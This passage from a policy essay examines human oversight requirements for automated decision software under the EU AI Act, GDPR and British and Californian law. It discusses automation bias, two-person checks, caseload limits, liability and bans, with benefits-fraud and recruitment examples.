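| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The caseworker knows that the software has no employment dates, and notices if flags suddenly double |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that a high score may lead her to overlook contrary evidence |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 70 means |
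| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can clear a flag |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt the software without halting payments |

Baum and Laux point out that these duties under Article 14 require someone prepared and able to correct a decision, whereas many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring someone in the loop.

Staff can learn a system's known limits, so the first duty is partly realistic. It is harder to meet when the provider has built the system on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine software that uses such a model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The software's provider is legally responsible for it but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The recruiter may then struggle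 to oversee the software. The paper analyses an imagined system, worked out with a bank's developers and compliance staff, and doesn't measure how recruiters perform.

The provider could at least test the software on applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed and report which kinds it gets wrong. But that information would go out of date if the model's maker released a new version. A colleague who compares this month's scores with last month's is better placed to monitor for faults than a recruiter reading single applications.

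The second duty, staying aware of automation bias, has the weakest evidence behind it. A reminder did not stop the pilots in the simulated engine fire from trusting a false alarm, and a caseworker can know about the bias and still follow a wrong score.

Interpreting an output is easier, provided that the output has a definite meaning. A score of 70 could mean that 70 percent of such claims turn out to be fraudulent, or that this claim looks more suspicious than 70 percent of others. If only one claim in 100 is fraudulent, a claim that scores 70 in the second sense is probably honest. A provider can explain the difference in a sentence, and the office can test whether staff have understood it. But a caseworker can understand what a score means without knowing whether it is right in a particular case.

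Authority to override is the easiest of the five for a lawmaker to secure, because the provider can supply an override button and the office can change its rules. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had this authority but did not use it well. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override but sets no standard for the results.

The duty to provide a "stop" button or something similar suits sudden, visible failures. The button works only if there is a safe state to stop in, such as continuing to pay existing claimants until someone has checked their files. The office also needs people who still know how to do the software's work in the meantime, and it will hesitate to press the button if it has dismissed them. If the software makes 200 decisions a week and each would take a caseworker twenty minutes, the office needs about 67 hours of work a week, or nearly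 two full-time staff.

### When two people must check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about four. If both wrongly confirm the same 20, the second check catches none of them. Two people who look at the same pair of photographs, knowing that the computer has declared a match, will probably both confirm somewhere between four and 20. The rule also causes more genuine matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10 percent of them and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject up to about 19 percent.

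EU or national law can exempt police, border control, migration and asylum from the second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit.

### What the organisation owes its overseers

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

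Article 26 includes several of Wagner's criteria for real control, but it does not mention time. A regulator could argue that an overseer with three minutes per claim lacks "the necessary support". An office could reply that support means a helpline and a manual. Until a court or regulator settles this, an office might meet every condition in the article and still set a target that leaves overseers too little time to check claims.

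The 2026 amendments also softened a more general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 will still require training for overseers of high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. Softening the general duty may not matter much, since general AI training seems to do little to protect people from wrong advice.

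### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

A provider can easily comply on paper with the duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, for example by putting a warning on the login screen and adding an hour to the training course. The Act doesn't require the warning to affect what people do.

Suppose a regulator investigates a caseworker who approved a wrong flag. She may have trusted the software too much, she may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake as the software, or the dismissal letter may never have arrived. The record would be the same in all three cases. Asking her would not settle the question, because she may misremember, as the pilots in the simulator did. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the provider designed the screen, the office set the caseload, and each could blame the other for her mistake.

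Experiments can detect automation bias that records don't show. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, both with and without AI. The study attributed 45.5 percent of the errors they made with the AI to automation bias. The researchers could calculate this because they had the same clinicians' answers without the AI, which an ordinary office doesn't keep. A regulator could therefore enforce a duty to run this kind of comparison and keep the bias below a stated level, but it would have almost nothing to measure under a duty to be aware of the bias. The unfinished standard on oversight would be a natural place to describe the test.

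### The British and Californian tests

Other countries have written their own requirements for human involvement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) mentions Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, whose rules are less specific than the AI Act's. Britain and California have recently tried to define what counts as human involvement.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

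California's rules, issued by the state's privacy agency, apply to businesses but not to public benefits offices. They cover important decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply. A business is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

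| | GDPR, with the authorities' guidelines | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do or have | Authority, competence and a look at all relevant data | "Meaningful" involvement, which the Act leaves open | Ability to interpret the output, a review of it and other relevant information, and authority |
| If nobody meets the test | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards | The business generally owes notice, an opt-out and an explanation, with exceptions |

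The British wording can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but an employer cannot be sure in advance whether it complies. California's three conditions are easier to check, but also easier to satisfy without protecting anyone, because none of them depends on how many errors the person catches. An experienced radiologist reading mammograms could meet all three and still follow wrong suggestions, as many did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

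The consequences of failing the test differ more than the definitions do. In Britain, an organisation that fails can usually carry on if it informs people, lets them object and gives them access to a person who can intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations therefore have less reason to appoint a token reviewer, because admitting that software makes the decisions has milder consequences. But more people will receive decisions that nobody has looked at, and a person will consider their case only if they complain.

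### Proof that oversight works

Lawmakers could require evidence that overseers catch errors before anyone relies on those overseers, as Green proposes for government algorithms. The AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, but not to show that the measures work.

The main objection to testing oversight is that a good test takes a lot of staff time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether people use it well. If 20 caseworkers each review 100 known claims at 20 minutes per claim, the test takes 667 hours. That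 is about four months' work for one person, which a small council could hardly spare.

A provider that sells the same software to 300 councils could run the test much more easily, because the work would come to little over two hours per customer. Article 14 already lets providers identify measures for deployers to carry out. A provider could report, for example, that caseworkers caught 70 percent of known errors when they had twenty minutes per claim and the employment dates on screen. A council that allowed three minutes would be using the software outside the tested conditions. The result might not hold after a year of routine work, so somebody would have to repeat the test.

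### Limits on caseloads

A law could set the time per decision directly. As a precedent, American federal rules limit technicians who examine cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides a day, because a tired or hurried technician can miss the few abnormal cells. An inspector can check such a limit from the records, without judging anyone's state of mind.

But a legal minimum can't make anyone use the time well. A single figure also wouldn't suit every claim, since comparing two dates takes a minute and assessing a disputed separation may take a morning. A fifteen-minute minimum for every claim would waste hours on the easy ones. Limits are more promising when decisions closely resemble one another, as slides do, or when the limit is a condition set in response to test results.

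### Treating followed recommendations as automated

The EDPS advises treating a system that people follow heavily as though it ran on its own, and overseeing it effectively. It calls this a "presumption of automation by default" and does not present it as an interpretation of the law. If a legislature adopted the presumption as a rule under Article 22, an office whose staff nearly always followed the software would need a legal basis for automated decisions and would have to give claimants the accompanying safeguards.

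This would remove the advantage of using a token reviewer without requiring anyone to prove that the reviewer was careless. It extends the reasoning in SCHUFA to offices that produce their own scores.

An override rate can't show whether staff follow a system closely because it is right. If the law presumed decisions were automated whenever staff agreed with more than 95 percent of recommendations, managers could ask staff to reject a few more to stay under the threshold. An office should therefore be able to rebut the presumption by showing, with planted cases or a sample of thorough investigations, that its staff catch errors. The consequences of being labeled automated should be mild enough that an honest office would accept the label rather than invent disagreements. Giving every claimant a notice and a phone number answered by a person would be a reasonable minimum.

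The EDPS also doesn't resolve a difficulty with the presumption. If staff follow the software because nobody can check its predictions, an instruction to arrange effective oversight may be impossible to carry out.

### Liability for the organisation

Another approach is to make the organisation pay for wrong decisions and let it work out how to prevent them. It then has a reason to give caseworkers time to check decisions, or to stop using them as checkers if they do not help.

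Claimants can already seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including Article 22. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove harm by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, under which courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective or caused the damage. That directive is aimed at manufacturers and covers injury and damage to property, so it would do little for someone who lost three months of benefit payments.

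Liability is a weak deterrent when few people claim compensation. Suppose an office wrongly stops 200 payments a year and each mistake costs the claimant 600 euros, for a total of 120,000 euros. If only 4 percent of the claimants seek compensation, roughly the share who objected in the Dutch case, the office pays eight people a total of 4,800 euros, far less than a caseworker's salary. To bear the full cost of its errors, the office would have to pay each successful claimant 25 times their loss.

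Bauer's model of contracts between a provider and its customers runs into the same arithmetic. He argues that customers cannot see whether oversight is real, so a provider has to prove it by promising to pay if it fails. The promise makes the customer whole only if:

**promised payment ≥ loss ÷ chance of proving the failure**

If the loss is 10,000 euros and the customer can prove the failure 40 percent of the time, the provider has to promise 25,000 euros for the expected payment to equal the loss. Courts in some countries would treat so large a sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and the provider may not have the money. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model from legal sources and his own earlier work, and he knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as a reason to enforce a larger payment. Still, the calculation shows why ordinary damages may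 not persuade a provider to pay for careful reviewers.

Regulators can supplement private claims with fines, which do not require each claimant to come forward. But fining a public office takes money from the budget that pays for caseworkers, so an order to stop using the software may be more effective.

### Prohibition

Where no one can oversee a system well enough, a legislature can ban its use. The AI Act has prohibited some practices since February 2025, including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in education. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban protects people without depending on an overseer's attention, and it suits uses that would be wrong even if the software were accurate.

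Even the bans can depend on a person's involvement. The Act prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but it allows AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. A police force that wanted to keep its software could claim that an officer had made such an assessment first, and an inspector would again have to determine how much the officer had contributed.

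A provider could also use the law's definitions to avoid its rules, by renaming a score and keeping the method. Software that infers from an applicant's voice whether she is anxious probably counts as emotion recognition, while software that scores her creativity from the same recording may not.

The main objection to a wider ban is that people would lose the benefits of systems that help. A ban on AI in cancer screening, for example, would have prevented the gains in the Swedish trial. A ban also returns decisions to people, who make many mistakes too, as Michigan's fraud reviewers did. Before banning fraud software, a legislature would need to know how often caseworkers wrongly accuse claimants without it.
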